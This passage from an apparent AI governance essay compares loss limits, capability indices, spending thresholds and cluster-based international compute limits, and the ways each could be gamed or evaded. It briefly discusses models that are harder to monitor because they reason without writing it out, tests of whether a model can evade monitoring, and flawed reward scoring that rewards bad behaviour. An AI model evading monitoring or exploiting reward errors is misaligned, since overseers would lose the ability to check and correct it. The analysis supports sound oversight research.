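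A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan warns that developers would respond by putting a smaller base model through much more reinforcement learning, and might move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit would not apply. This could be more dangerous than larger pre-training runs, because Anthropic trains in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and a scoring mistake in just one can reward bad behaviour. Pachocki argues that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

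A limit also gives developers a reason to make their loss look worse. In an extreme example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), a model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable yet have infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that, but they might not notice an unusual tokenizer or a change in training objective, which could also have honest reasons. Customers don't pay for low pre-training loss, so making it worse costs a company little. Larsen and colleagues still support such a limit as part of a slowdown if a third party enforces it. They would prefer to limit algorithmic research too, since companies could otherwise save up improvements and use them all as soon as the limit ended.

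Capability indices treat all derived models alike because they measure the finished model. Kaplan prefers them partly because a company that wants its model to score lower usually has to make the product worse or lie about the results. S's score would reflect gains from T's teaching, a successful merge or a round of reinforcement learning, and nobody would need a record of how S's developer achieved them.

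But a single index can hide specialised skills. Ho and colleagues' method underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a programming test and overestimated several Claude models' scores on a test that uses images. A derived model such as Composer 2 could be excellent at finding security flaws and unremarkable overall. Scores are also uncertain by a few points, even for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, with a range of 146.6 to 152.6, so it would be unclear whether the law covers it under a limit of 150. A developer also can't calculate a model's score before training it, though it can calculate the compute.

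Tests at release also come late if the developer already uses the model in its own research. 机器之心 lists three unreleased Anthropic models, and the latest scored 186.3 in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan's own proposal therefore combines several measures: loss as an early warning, a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would test unreleased models, and a company might wait some days before using a new model for AI research.

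A trigger based on spending applies to the developer instead of the model. It avoids most of the counting problems because spending on experiments, failed runs, teacher models and data generation all appears in the company's accounts, and nobody has to divide it among models. Once a company is above the limit, all its models are covered, including small student models. New York's original bill used a spending condition of $100 million.

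The weakness of a spending limit is that someone else may have paid for much of a derived model's capability. At the 2024 prices, training S and running T for it costs about $7 million, and training T as well brings the total to $28 million. Cursor's estimated share of Composer 2's compute would cost about $13 million, although the model's total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold. A spending limit low enough to cover such companies would also cover many that do nothing of concern. Spending limits are better suited to supervising the largest developers, including their internal models, than to finding a small company with an unusually capable derived model.

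Anthropic's measurements of how it allocates compute separate research from serving customers, which could make regulatory supervision more informative. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies agree to slow down, so a regulator could follow changes over time. The regulator would still need tests to find out what any one model can do.

### International compute limits

Low totals are a bigger problem for proposed international agreements than for national reporting rules. When a model escapes a reporting rule, the regulator learns about it late. But an agreement to limit training has to stop such models from being built, and most proposals would do this by monitoring large clusters of chips.

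backslashN gives the example of a proposal called Plan A, in which countries could safely publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If Anthropic can train frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or already are. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

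Nesov replies that the relevant figure is the compute required for the more dangerous capabilities, not the compute most Claude models used. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods need a third as much. A secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. These figures are guesses, but Nesov's distinction is right. An agreement can allow many models below 10^26 FLOP if it is aimed at models stronger than any that exist today, but probably not if it is aimed at abilities that appeared in 2025.

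Inspectors' margin for detecting a training run depends on how many chips it needs. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 needs about 29,000 of them, a cluster that is hard to hide. After one more year of sixfold efficiency gains, 4,900 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and a developer willing to take 200 days would need half as many. Limits based on clusters therefore work only temporarily, and for how long depends on whether the agreement also slows algorithmic research or, as in Plan A, publishes it.

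A secret project can finish sooner if it obtains the weights of a strong model, because it does not have to repeat the pre-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training takes this into account, but a run of that size needs only about 29 H100s for 100 days. Those chips would fit in a small server room, so inspectors could not find the project by counting chips. For such projects, keeping the strongest models' weights from being stolen or published would matter more than any limit on compute.
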